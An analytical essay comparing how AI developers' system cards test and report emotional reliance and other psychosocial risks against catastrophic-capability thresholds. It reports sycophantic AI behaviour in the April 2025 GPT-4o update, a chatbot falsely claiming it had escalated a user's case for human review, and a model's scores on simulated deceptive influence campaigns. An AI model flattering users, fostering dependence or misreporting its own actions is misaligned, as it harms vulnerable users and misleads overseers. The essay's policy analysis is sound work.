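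Anthropic defines warmth as a positive attitude towards the user, including during disagreement, and calls Mythos 5.1's lower warmth a regression. Most users would probably agree. However, warmth might also make it easier to become attached to a chatbot, and the audit doesn't measure whether this harms users. A developer that rewards warmth without tracking dependence could make its model worse for some users while its scores improve.

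The audit's averages would also hide a problem confined to a small group of users. The judge scores sessions on almost every dimension regardless of subject, so the average for encouraging delusions includes sessions about coding and personal finance. Anthropic warns that this makes absolute scores hard to interpret and recommends using them mainly to compare models. If 40 of the 2,100 scenarios involved a user who was growing dependent, and the model's average score for harmful behaviour in those 40 rose from 2 to 6 out of 10, the overall average would rise by less than 0.1. Anthropic could solve this by publishing a separate average for the scenarios where a behaviour is likely to occur.

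Another dimension of the audit already covers emotional reliance in principle. It measures actions that clearly violate Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on the model's values and behaviour. Under the constitution, Claude can give emotional support but should care whether the person has other good sources of support, and should avoid encouraging reliance that the person wouldn't endorse on reflection. A reply that urged a user to give up their friends would violate it. But this dimension combines all violations of the constitution, so a reader can't tell whether a change in the score is related to emotional reliance.

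Anthropic lists seven possible blind spots in the audit, including unrealistic scenarios, limited coverage of very long conversations and a reliance on English. The list doesn't include the same person returning to the model day after day, which is how emotional reliance usually develops. The investigator can run dozens of separate conversations within one session, so Anthropic already has much of what it needs to simulate a returning user.

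### Earlier and later Claude cards

Anthropic has expanded its mental health tests over 2026. Its February card for Claude Opus 4.6 had a section on "user wellbeing" that covered child safety, suicide and self-harm, and eating disorders. Disordered eating became a standalone evaluation in the card for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Section 8*, a set of third-party notes on that card. By the time of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic was using the two mental health headings it kept for Fable 5.1.

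The notes also record a large jump in the suicide and self-harm score, with Mythos Preview behaving appropriately in 94% of multi-turn conversations, against 64% for Opus 4.6. *Section 8* attributes the improvement to updated graders, which tested whether the model referred people to crisis services and what role it took on. Testing the model's role is close to testing whether Claude acts as a confidant, so Anthropic may already be grading some of the relevant behaviour in its suicide test.

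Mythos 5, a later model in the same line, scored 54% in the September card, 40 points below Mythos Preview's 94%. Anthropic routinely updates its evaluations, so a harder test could explain some of the drop, and a real decline in the model's behavior could explain some too. In the June card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported regressions in how the model handled discussions of suicide and self-harm, and wrote that updates to the claude.ai system prompt had largely fixed them. Anthropic would have to run Mythos Preview on the September test to separate the two causes.

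The June and September cards each describe weaknesses in the underlying model that Anthropic compensated for with instructions to the model on its own website. This approach is quick and seems to work, but it doesn't help companies that build on Claude without equivalent instructions.

Claude Opus 5.5 followed on September 22. Anthropic writes that the model's mental health results were comparable to those of Opus 5. The opening summary gives more detail on misuse risks, reporting better results in conversations about biological weapons and worse results on surveillance and influence operations.

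Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents them as models for the hardest technical problems. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviews the new system card, focusing on what changed. Several of its 37 headings are about tests of escaping a sandbox or evading oversight, and none mentions mental health or emotional reliance. That is weak evidence that Anthropic added no prominent new test of emotional reliance, since a commentator interested mainly in catastrophic risks could pass over a small one.

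### What Anthropic publishes outside its cards

Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* concentrates on suicide and self-harm and on sycophancy. It describes a test in which a model continues real past conversations. Unlike a fresh conversation, this shows whether a new model will change course when the earlier replies were poor. The same method would work well for emotional reliance. Anthropic could take conversations in which an older Claude had accepted the role of a user's only friend and see whether the newer model gently encouraged the user to connect with other people or continued in that role.

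Anthropic has also published a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm, which describes how it trains Claude and how it detects and responds to users at risk. The protocol doesn't address people who have become dependent on Claude but are in no immediate danger. But Anthropic clearly recognises that risk, as *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* quotes an instruction that Claude not let users develop emotional attachment or dependence.

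Anthropic first measured emotional use on a large scale in *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025). It used an automated tool to search about 4.5 million conversations, without staff reading them individually, for "affective" ones, in which people came to Claude for emotional or psychological needs such as relationship advice, coaching, counselling or company. These made up 2.9% of the total, while companionship and roleplay together accounted for less than 0.5%.

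The 2.9% figure is the share of conversations in which people ask for support. It doesn't measure dependence, and it may miss someone who is attached to Claude but talks to it mostly about work. It also can't be converted into a share of people without knowing how the conversations are distributed among users, because a few people who seek support every night could produce the same figure as many people who each do so once.

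The study found that Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations, usually to protect the user's wellbeing. Users' language became slightly more positive by the end. That could mean Claude helped, but people also tend to sound more cheerful when they thank someone and say goodbye. Because the researchers looked at single conversations, they couldn't tell whether the same people felt better the following week or needed Claude more. They noticed that long conversations that began as coaching or counselling sometimes turned into companionship, a gradual change that a test starting with a declaration of love would miss.

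A later study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), comes much closer to measuring emotional reliance. It used automated classifiers to check 1.5 million claude.ai conversations for signs that users might be losing autonomy. The researchers looked at whether a conversation could lead someone to form distorted beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act out of line with their values. Severe potential for any of these appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

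The researchers also looked for conditions that make such a loss of autonomy more likely, including attachment and dependence. Severe attachment appeared in about one conversation in 1,200 and severe dependence in about one in 2,500. These figures are the closest Anthropic has come to estimating how common emotional reliance is. The rates, roughly 0.08% and 0.04%, look lower than OpenAI's 0.15%, but OpenAI measured the share of users in a week, while Anthropic measured the share of conversations. A person who shows dependence in one of ten conversations that week would count as one affected user under OpenAI's method, but as one affected conversation out of ten under Anthropic's.

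Users tended to rate the potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than others. This is a serious problem for any developer that uses ratings to judge wellbeing, because satisfaction could rise even as more conversations weaken users' independence. Among conversations with user feedback, the potentially disempowering share grew between late 2024 and late 2025. The study couldn't establish why, and people who leave feedback may differ from those who don't.

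Still, *Who's in Charge?* shows that Anthropic can search for attachment and dependence in real use without a questionnaire. Anthropic could run the same classifiers on a fixed schedule and publish the rates for each model. The Fable 5.1 card, published more than seven months after the study, includes no such rate. The classifiers process only what people write, so they would still miss a user who has stopped phoning her sister but never mentions it. But unlike a one-off study, a regular series would let outsiders follow the rates between cards.

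### Google and xAI

Google's cards are much shorter than Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) describes model cards as a source of essential information on limitations, mitigations and safety performance, and notes that the company may update them.

Google's November 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro has a table of automated safety tests covering text, other languages, images, tone and needless refusals. It gives each result as a percentage change from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google reports separately on severe risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Neither the table nor the reporting on severe risks lists emotional reliance as an area.

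Adding emotional reliance to Google's table would be of limited use, because the table gives percentage changes, which don't show how often either model failed. The reductions OpenAI reported in October 2025 have the same problem.

xAI organises its card around misuse and loss of control. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) assesses the model on these two risks and then on three capabilities that could serve good or bad purposes: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; and harmful manipulation. A model that encouraged a lonely user to depend on it would not fit naturally into any of these. Manipulation is the nearest, but a person can become dependent on a model that has no aim of manipulating them and that nobody is using to do so.

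The omission matters more for xAI than for a company that sells mainly to programmers, because xAI's Grok app has offered animated companions since July 2025, including Ani, a flirtatious anime character. People who choose these companions are looking for some kind of emotional connection, so xAI would learn little about them by testing ordinary question-and-answer chats. It could test the companion as users experience it, with its voice, character and memory, and report the results separately.

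xAI has published figures on a related problem. In its card for Grok 4.1, from November 2025, it reported a sycophancy rate of roughly 0.2, compared with 0.07 for Grok 4. The company deserves some credit for printing an unflattering number. However, sycophancy of that kind concerns whether the model gives in to a user's mistaken view, and a companion that corrects every factual error can still become the centre of someone's life.

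### Meta and Chinese developers

Meta's April 2025 card for Llama 4 lists three critical areas for testing: weapons of mass destruction, child safety and cyberattacks. Child safety covers some risks to users, but not an adult's dependence on a chatbot. Llama 4 predates Meta's Muse agent, and a test of the model alone wouldn't measure the effect of an agent that acts for the same person every day.

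Chinese developers usually publish their test results in technical reports. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 (2025) describes attempts to provoke the model into bad answers in five categories: harmful content, crime, misinformation, privacy and security. Alibaba's report on Qwen3 (2025) has a group of results called "alignment", but these measure how well the models follow instructions and write. Neither set of tests includes emotional reliance.

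These 2025 documents are too old to show what Meta, Moonshot or Alibaba test now. Anyone can download the weights of Llama 4, Kimi K2 and many Qwen3 models, so another company can add a persona, a memory and a romantic voice, and the original developer may never learn how users respond. The developer can still test how readily the model encourages dependence when given such a persona, but only the company that runs the app can measure what happens to its users.

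The table below shows whether each developer names emotional reliance, tests for it, publishes a score and reports later results. "Not listed" means emotional reliance is not among the risk or test areas described above.

| Developer and document | Named | Tested | Scored | Followed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cards from August 2024 to November 2026 | Yes | Yes, since October 2025 | Yes; 0.961 for GPT-5.6 Sol | Partly; repeated tests, but no findings in the Astra card from the investigation promised in August 2026 |
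| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 card, September 2026 | Indirectly, in the remark on confidants | Partly, through expert review and related audit measures | No | Partly; usage studies outside the cards, but no regular rate |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro card, November 2025 | Not listed | Not listed | No score listed | Not listed |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 card, April 2026 | Not listed | Not listed | No score listed | Not listed |
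| Meta, Llama 4 card, April 2025 | Not listed | Not listed | No score listed | Not listed |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2 report, 2025 | Not listed | Not listed | No score listed | Not listed |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 report, 2025 | Not listed | Not listed | No score listed | Not listed |

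## The case for centring system cards on catastrophic capabilities

The case for devoting most of a system card to catastrophic capabilities starts with the decision the card accompanies, which is whether to release the model. If a model can guide a novice to a working biological weapon, one malicious user could cause a catastrophe. The developer has to act before release because it can't take back instructions that a user has already saved. It also has a fair chance of finding the danger in time, because experts can examine what the model can do before anyone outside the company uses it.

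Emotional reliance forms slowly, so a developer could see it before launch only by running a long trial, and would probably have a newer model by the time the trial ended. Once there is evidence, the developer can change the product for everyone within days, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

Defenders of this view can still think that psychosocial risks are important. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said in Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) that the purpose of the company's framework for severe risks "is to focus on catastrophic risks" and that it was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI."

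These rules have affected how OpenAI handles its models. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the unreleased GPT-6 Astra, one level above its rating for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, described work to secure the company's research environments and monitor its models' reasoning, and linked the pace of development to such safeguards. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on September 1, confirmed the critical rating and the need for stronger safeguards. The threshold changed the conditions of Astra's release but didn't prevent it, and OpenAI released the model two days later. OpenAI has no score for emotional reliance that would trigger a similar process.

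### How OpenAI selects the risks it tracks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. The company set this high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. It closely tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

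Each tracked category has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, such as by helping a novice make a known biological threat. It reaches Critical if it creates a new route, such as by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel agent. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one. In all three categories, OpenAI also says it will halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides, and a board committee provides oversight.

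Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI doesn't apply these criteria to emotional reliance in the framework, but an outsider can.

To count as plausible, a risk needs an identifiable causal pathway from frontier AI to severe harm. For example, a man could rely on a chatbot for all his company, withdraw from his friends and have nobody to turn to in a crisis. If 0.15% of a billion weekly users show signs of heightened attachment, and one in 500 of those 1.5 million people died or was gravely injured as a result, there would be 3,000 victims. Nobody has shown that the true rate is anywhere near one in 500, but the criterion requires only a pathway, so emotional reliance arguably meets it.

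Emotional reliance does worse on measurability. OpenAI wants tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for severe harm, and it is hard to name such a capability for emotional reliance. Holding a warm, attentive conversation is part of being a good assistant. Whether someone becomes reliant also depends on the product's memory and persona, and on what else is going on in that person's life. Users of the companion app Soulmate grieved when it shut down, although it was not a frontier model. A more capable model might even be better at noticing dependence and encouraging the user to see friends. A capability threshold would therefore work poorly here even if researchers could measure the harm itself very well.

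Whether harm from emotional reliance counts as severe depends on the definition. OpenAI's definition specifies a number of victims but no time limit, and it doesn't require a single event. It could therefore cover thousands of suicide attempts over several years, if the chatbot caused them, but not thousands of lost friendships. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements, gives more than 50 deaths from a single incident as one example of severe harm, which fits slow harms less well. Most cases of emotional reliance fall far below either standard.

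A risk is net new if the tools of 2021 could not have produced the same outcome at the same scale, at the same cost, or through the same kind of actor. People could already become attached to chatbots such as Replika in 2021, but no app with a billion users offered a fluent companion at any hour. Emotional reliance therefore counts as net new only if the description of the risk includes its scale.

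The last criterion is the hardest for emotional reliance to meet. It requires the harm to be felt immediately, or to be inevitable because no feasible measure could remedy it. Reliance builds slowly, a developer can alter the product in the meantime, and many people can presumably recover. A suicide is irreversible, but if it follows months of withdrawal, other people had months when they might have intervened. Because OpenAI requires all five criteria, the problems with measurability and timing are enough to exclude emotional reliance.

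### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI once tracked a social risk in this way. The first version of its framework, from December 2023, included persuasion as one of four tracked categories. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025. Axios reported that the company's recent models had reached "medium" risk in that category by then.

The timing made some people suspicious. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that, under the old rules, OpenAI had said it would not release a model above medium risk, so a model rated one level higher on persuasion could have been blocked. The 2025 version dropped that rule too, so a "High" rating would now require safeguards rather than block release. Nothing shows that OpenAI removed persuasion to avoid a blocked release. Still, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would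 be troubling if companies gave risks lower priority just as their models were "inching up" on them.

OpenAI says that persuasion does not fit the framework's criteria and that many of its dangers need society-wide solutions. The company moved the subject to its other policies. It prohibits the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigates influence operations, and supports work on labelling where online content comes from. In the same passage, it says that it continues to study the "persuasive and relational capabilities" of its models, including how these affect emotional wellbeing. OpenAI therefore left both persuasion and the emotional effects of its models outside the framework.

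OpenAI doesn't specify which criterion persuasion failed to meet. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz concludes that the only technical explanation is the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He accepts part of the reasoning, since a harm that people can deal with after it starts has less need to be on the list. But he thinks persuasion could be impossible to undo, because the people who had been persuaded would not want to undo it.

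A milder version of that problem could arise with emotional reliance. If dependent users are also satisfied, as the ratings in Anthropic's study of disempowering conversations suggest, they won't complain, and they may object when the developer tries to make the model less of a confidant. The developer can still change the product, but it has weaker evidence that it should.

Goldman and Kahn also spoke to an anonymous AI safety researcher, unaffiliated with OpenAI, who defended the removal. The researcher thought that persuasion was hard to evaluate before release, had more mixed uses than help with weapons, and could reasonably be handled through terms of service. Persuasion does have good uses, since researchers at Cornell and MIT have used chatbot conversations to get people to question conspiracy theories, and a limit on persuasive ability would restrict that too. A chatbot's skill at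 comforting people can likewise help a user through a divorce or keep them from calling their brother for support.

Terms of service work less well for emotional reliance, though. OpenAI can close the account of a political consultant who breaks its rules by using ChatGPT to write deceptive campaign messages. But someone who talks to ChatGPT for five hours every night hasn't broken any rule, and closing their account might do more harm than leaving it open.

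### What a catastrophic risk assessment contains

Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons in the Fable 5.1 card, which runs to about 16 pages, is an example of the focus on catastrophic capabilities. It begins with two threat models that also serve as thresholds. CB-1 covers help for novices who want to make known weapons, and CB-2 covers new weapons. A model would reach CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it instead of having to recruit one of the few world-leading specialists.

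Anthropic then had biology and chemistry experts work with the model. The biology experts, who used it to plan attacks, gave its help a median rating of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemistry experts thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but another gave it 0. No expert has yet rated any Claude model equal to a world-leading expert.

In a separate exercise run with an outside firm, Frontier Design Group, five biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using language models. They had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the teams included specialists in plant disease and three did not. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the others, and seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without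 the model. The sample was small, and Anthropic describes no comparison team that worked without the model. The exercise still provides some evidence of how much a real biologist gains from using Claude, which simulated experts could not provide.

Outside organisations also supplied several of the automated tests. The model scored 0.58 on a virology test from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, provided unpublished data for a task on designing RNA sequences. The results of 57 people had already set a human baseline for that task.

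Based on this evidence, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but concludes that it falls short of CB-2, because the model rarely produces new ideas, makes overoptimistic plans and sometimes misreports the findings of papers it cites. Anthropic also admits that most of the expert work used an earlier version of the model without its usual safety training, and that this version may have been worse in these respects than the final one.

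Because of this judgement, the public version, Fable 5.1, runs with classifiers that block dangerous biology requests in real time, and only vetted users can get the version with looser limits. Anthropic also pays people who find ways around the safeguards and protects the model's weights against theft. It kept extra restrictions on advanced biology research even though it had judged the model to be below CB-2, the threshold that would have required them.

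The mental health section of the same card has few of these parts:

| Element | Chemical and biological weapons | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Two, each specifying who could do what with the model's help | Types of risky request and conversation; no account of how reliance develops |
| Threshold | CB-1 and CB-2, plus scores that count as notable | Pass or fail for each reply or conversation, but no required pass rate |
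| Work with people | Expert attack planning and a 16-hour team exercise | Anthropic's policy experts read test conversations with simulated users |
| Outside testers | Expert panels, Frontier Design Group and Dyno Therapeutics, among others | None named |
| Judgement | The model has CB-1 for practical purposes, but not CB-2 | The model performs about as well as Mythos 5, with some better and some worse behaviours |
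| Consequence | Blocking classifiers and restricted access | A revised system prompt on claude.ai and advice to other companies |

The lack of a stated minimum pass rate matters most for outside readers. Without a system prompt, the model responded appropriately in 60% of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, but a reader can't tell whether a rate of 40% or 20% would have delayed the release. In biology, by contrast, a reader knows in advance what Anthropic will do if it thinks a model has reached CB-1.

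Some of the other differences are easier to defend. Anthropic found a fault in how the model talks about self-harm and partly corrected it before launch with a few lines of text, which is how defenders of the catastrophic focus say such problems should be handled. A fix like that would not make a model safe to release if it could design a new pathogen.

However, the biology section weakens the argument that only catastrophic capabilities can be measured well enough for a threshold. The chemistry experts disagreed almost as much as their scale allowed, though none gave the top mark. Anthropic considers its automated tests necessary but not sufficient, and it settled the question of CB-1 by judgement. It set a threshold and acted on it despite this uncertainty, so uncertainty alone can't be the reason for having no threshold elsewhere.

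### Harmful manipulation

Anthropic sets thresholds for one social harm, harmful manipulation. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust, and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

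To test for this, Anthropic put a version of the model with reduced safety training on simulated social media platforms. The model could create accounts, post and track its results during a campaign of several simulated weeks, while the platforms banned some of its accounts and limited how often it could post. In one scenario it tried to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other to inflame divisions within a country. On the hardest setting, its median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, compared with 24.0 and 23.5 for Mythos 5.

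Those scores are in the range Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive for two reasons. The model scored so close to the maximum that the test could no longer separate ability just below the threshold from ability above it. And Claude simulated the targets, whereas Tier 2 depends partly on things only people can experience, such as coming to trust the model or still holding a changed belief afterwards.

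Both reasons are sound, but Anthropic treats the uncertainty differently in biology. The biology tests are also some distance from the real harm, since nobody in them made a pathogen. Anthropic finds it difficult to say whether the model has crossed CB-1 and assumes that it has. It also finds it difficult to say whether the model has crossed Tier 2 in manipulation, but it doesn't apply that label as a precaution. It says that it is strengthening its safeguards while it builds a more realistic test, and that the normal version of the model refused both campaigns.

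A defender could reply that precaution should grow with the stakes, and that wrongly clearing a model that can help make bioweapons could kill far more people than wrongly clearing one that can produce propaganda. That is a good reason for the difference, but it is about severity, and someone who read only the manipulation section would think the only problem was measurement.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out three tiers each for hacking, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory, and thinks many of these risks are best addressed by monitoring after release instead of testing models beforehand. Google has a threshold for manipulation, so developers disagree about whether one is workable.

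None of this covers ordinary emotional reliance. Anthropic and OpenAI are concerned with someone who uses a model to deceive others, or with a model that strategically distorts people's behaviour. But a chatbot can become the centre of a person's life without it or anyone else trying to deceive them. Still, Anthropic says it lacks evidence for Tier 2 on whether real people come to trust the model over time. A study of emotional reliance would need similar evidence, so a single well-designed trial with volunteers could inform both.

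### Do the criteria exclude slow harms by construction?

Critics can object that emotional reliance could never have met OpenAI's criteria. A gradual, treatable harm fails the last criterion, however large it is. If chatbots left 100,000 people with serious depression over ten years, and each could in principle recover, the harm would be neither instantaneous nor irremediable. The measurability criterion is a second obstacle, because researchers have less reason to develop good tests for a harm that no framework tracks. Mowshowitz similarly objects that the framework applies only to specific dangers that someone has already named and can measure.

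*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives a more general version of this argument. It criticises the European Union's AI Act for tying systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. In finance, where the idea of systemic risk comes from, researchers focus on how institutions interact rather than on the properties of any one bank. Hacker and colleagues would assess a risk by its scale, its potential irreversibility, its tendency to spread unpredictably, and whether it does collective damage beyond the sum of individual harms.

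Their examples are discrimination, hallucinations and environmental effects, but their last question is also useful to ask about emotional reliance. If a few people in a town replace their friends with a chatbot, they bear most of the loss, but if a fifth of the town does so, people who never use chatbots will also have fewer friends available to see. It is not known whether anything like this is happening, and a test of one model's capabilities could not detect it.

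OpenAI has "research categories" for risks that don't yet meet its criteria, where it commits to developing threat models and better tests. They include nuclear weapons, which it can't study fully outside a classified setting. OpenAI could have moved persuasion there in 2025 and chose not to. Emotional reliance would fit awkwardly, since even these categories are for capabilities that might contribute to severe harm. But because this middle option exists, it is harder to argue that a risk must either be grounds for stopping a release or stay outside the framework.

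Supporters of a narrow framework reasonably argue that one covering every harm would lose its power to block releases. Almost every new model is worse than its predecessor at something. Fable 5.1 gave undesirable answers to harmful single requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than the model it replaced on emotional reliance. If each such result could block a release, the company would soon grant exceptions every month, and staff used to excusing small regressions might excuse a large danger. A short list of thresholds that a company rarely crosses is easier to enforce, and outsiders can more easily notice when the company ignores it.

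Even a short list of risks depends on the company's commitment to it. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, as long as it says so publicly, the overall risk doesn't meaningfully rise and its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's. In August 2026 it was also rewriting the whole framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the five criteria and the list of tracked risks could change.

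The reply is convincing about which risks should be able to stop a release, but much less so about what a system card should report, because a company can publish a result without letting it block a release. OpenAI's cards already include many results from outside the framework, and these haven't made it any harder to apply the Critical threshold to Astra.

The argument that developers can correct diffuse harms after release holds only if they look for those harms once people are using the product, and outsiders can rely on it only if developers publish what they find. OpenAI reported its live-user tests of August 2026 without figures, which falls short of the second condition.

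## The case for reporting psychosocial risks as rigorously

People who want psychosocial risks reported as rigorously as weapons risks are asking for better evidence. A developer would explain how the harm comes about, study real people, let outsiders test its claims and say beforehand which results would make it act, as Anthropic largely does for biological weapons. Clinicians, researchers who study AI's effects on society, bereaved parents and former AI company employees have all made versions of this argument. It doesn't require believing that both kinds of risk should block a release equally easily.

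In 2021, OpenAI's product safety team, led by Steven Adler, found that players of a role-playing game built on the company's models were steering many of its stories into sexual fantasies. OpenAI banned erotic uses, mainly because some users were becoming intensely attached to chatbots and the company had no good way to manage that. On October 14, 2025, chief executive Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had mitigated ChatGPT's mental health problems and would allow erotica for verified adults. He told critics that this was "just one example of us allowing more user freedom for adults" and not a retreat from mental health safeguards (Fortune, 2025).

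In a New York Times essay, reprinted as DT Next's *Moral hazard*, Adler asked OpenAI to prove that it had reduced the risks, though he did not object to erotica itself. He wanted regular reports on mental health, perhaps quarterly, like those that YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other safety problems. To people who worry mostly about catastrophe, he argued that harm to users' mental health is already visible and measurable, whereas a future model's ability to deceive its developer may not be. Outsiders have little reason to trust a company with that harder problem if it can't show that it is managing this one.

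### A small share of a very large number

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to it. That is about 1.2 million people, based on the 800 million weekly users Altman had reported earlier that month. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) used a count of 900 million users to estimate that 1.35 million showed signs of suicidal planning, which OpenAI had found equally common. If only 1% of the 1.2 million emotionally attached users were seriously worse off because of ChatGPT, that would be 12,000 people.

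Nobody knows whether one in a hundred is close to the true rate. OpenAI's estimate can't settle the question because the company counted signs of attachment, not harm, and small detection errors could change the count a lot.

The estimate also covers a single week. The yearly total would be 1.2 million if the same people show these signs every week, and about 62 million if they are different people each week. The first case would mean that a fairly small group has a lasting problem, and the second that many users go through a temporary state, perhaps after a break-up.

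OpenAI also estimated that 0.03% of messages showed signs of attachment. If the affected users wrote as many messages as everyone else, about one in five of their messages would have shown these signs. If they wrote five times as many, it would be about one in 25. Only OpenAI can check how much these users write and whether the same accounts show signs of attachment week after week, which is why the scale argument leads to a demand for disclosure.

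Adler complained that OpenAI gave no earlier figures to compare these with. The company did report that bad replies had become much rarer. But the number of attached users can grow even as the model's replies to them improve, and detecting that growth would require a second prevalence estimate made by the same method.

### What families and users find afterwards

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. NPR reports that her parents, her best friend and her therapist had not known how bad things were. Months later, the friend looked through Rottenberg's laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT therapist called Harry.

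Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. She can't be sure, because some people hide suicidal thoughts from everyone. If she is right, this is emotional reliance at its most serious. A test of single replies could easily have missed it, because ChatGPT did recommend the 988 crisis line, which is what such tests usually check for. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that people who intend to die need to be connected to a trained human, and that chatbots don't do this.

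Clinicians and health researchers have also asked for common standards. A study by the research organisation RAND found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all needed "further refinement" in how they answered questions about suicide, according to Fortune (2025). The researchers hoped to set benchmarks for such answers.

In a different case, which the user survived, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks over nearly a month in 2025 that he had discovered critical flaws in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analysed more than a million words of the transcripts. When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI. It replied that it had escalated the conversation and that the case was marked for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT has no such function. Brooks then wrote to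 OpenAI's support team, which first explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him.

Adler also writes that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. This matters more than the clumsy emails because it suggests that the company could already search its traffic for similar conversations. The public knows about Brooks's conversation because he gave the transcripts to a reporter.

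### The April 2025 GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a psychosocial problem got past the company's checks. By April 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in under a year, all focused on personality and helpfulness. In one stage of training such an update, the model writes responses, OpenAI rates them using a mix of reward signals, and training makes the higher-rated kind more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward sycophancy because users sometimes prefer a reply for agreeing with them. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

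Before launch, the update generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which cover areas such as maths, coding, chat and personality. The small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers about suicide and health.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model. Some said that this one "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. It was researching emotional reliance but had not made that work part of its release process. The company had to weigh good metrics against the testers' unease, and it decided to launch the model.

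The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could tell from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

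Adler points out that researchers had known about sycophancy for years and that a developer can test for it with less than $10 of computing. OpenAI had not included such a test in its release process.

A better system card for GPT-4o would not have helped here. OpenAI wrote cards for big launches, and it didn't announce this update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. A developer that took psychosocial risks as seriously as weapons risks would therefore have to test and report the changes it makes between cards.

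OpenAI began withdrawing the update within four days of starting the rollout, which is a fair point for anyone who thinks cards should concentrate on catastrophic risks. But the fault was blatant enough to show up over a weekend. An update that made users slightly more likely each month to stay in and talk to ChatGPT would have shown nothing alarming in that time. OpenAI's A/B tests measure ratings, preferences and usage patterns, and a person who is becoming dependent may look like a satisfied customer on all of these. The rollback also didn't end the wider problem, since Brooks's experience came in May.

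Withdrawing a product can also hurt the people who rely on it most. Adler's essay mentions a 35-year-old man who killed himself after losing a ChatGPT persona he loved. Because of this risk, waiting until after release to fix problems is less safe for emotional reliance than for most software faults.

OpenAI drew some of the same conclusions. In May 2025 it promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It listed hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, but not emotional reliance. It published its first score for emotional reliance in late October, almost six months after admitting that its release process didn't cover it, and it hasn't stated what score would stop a launch.

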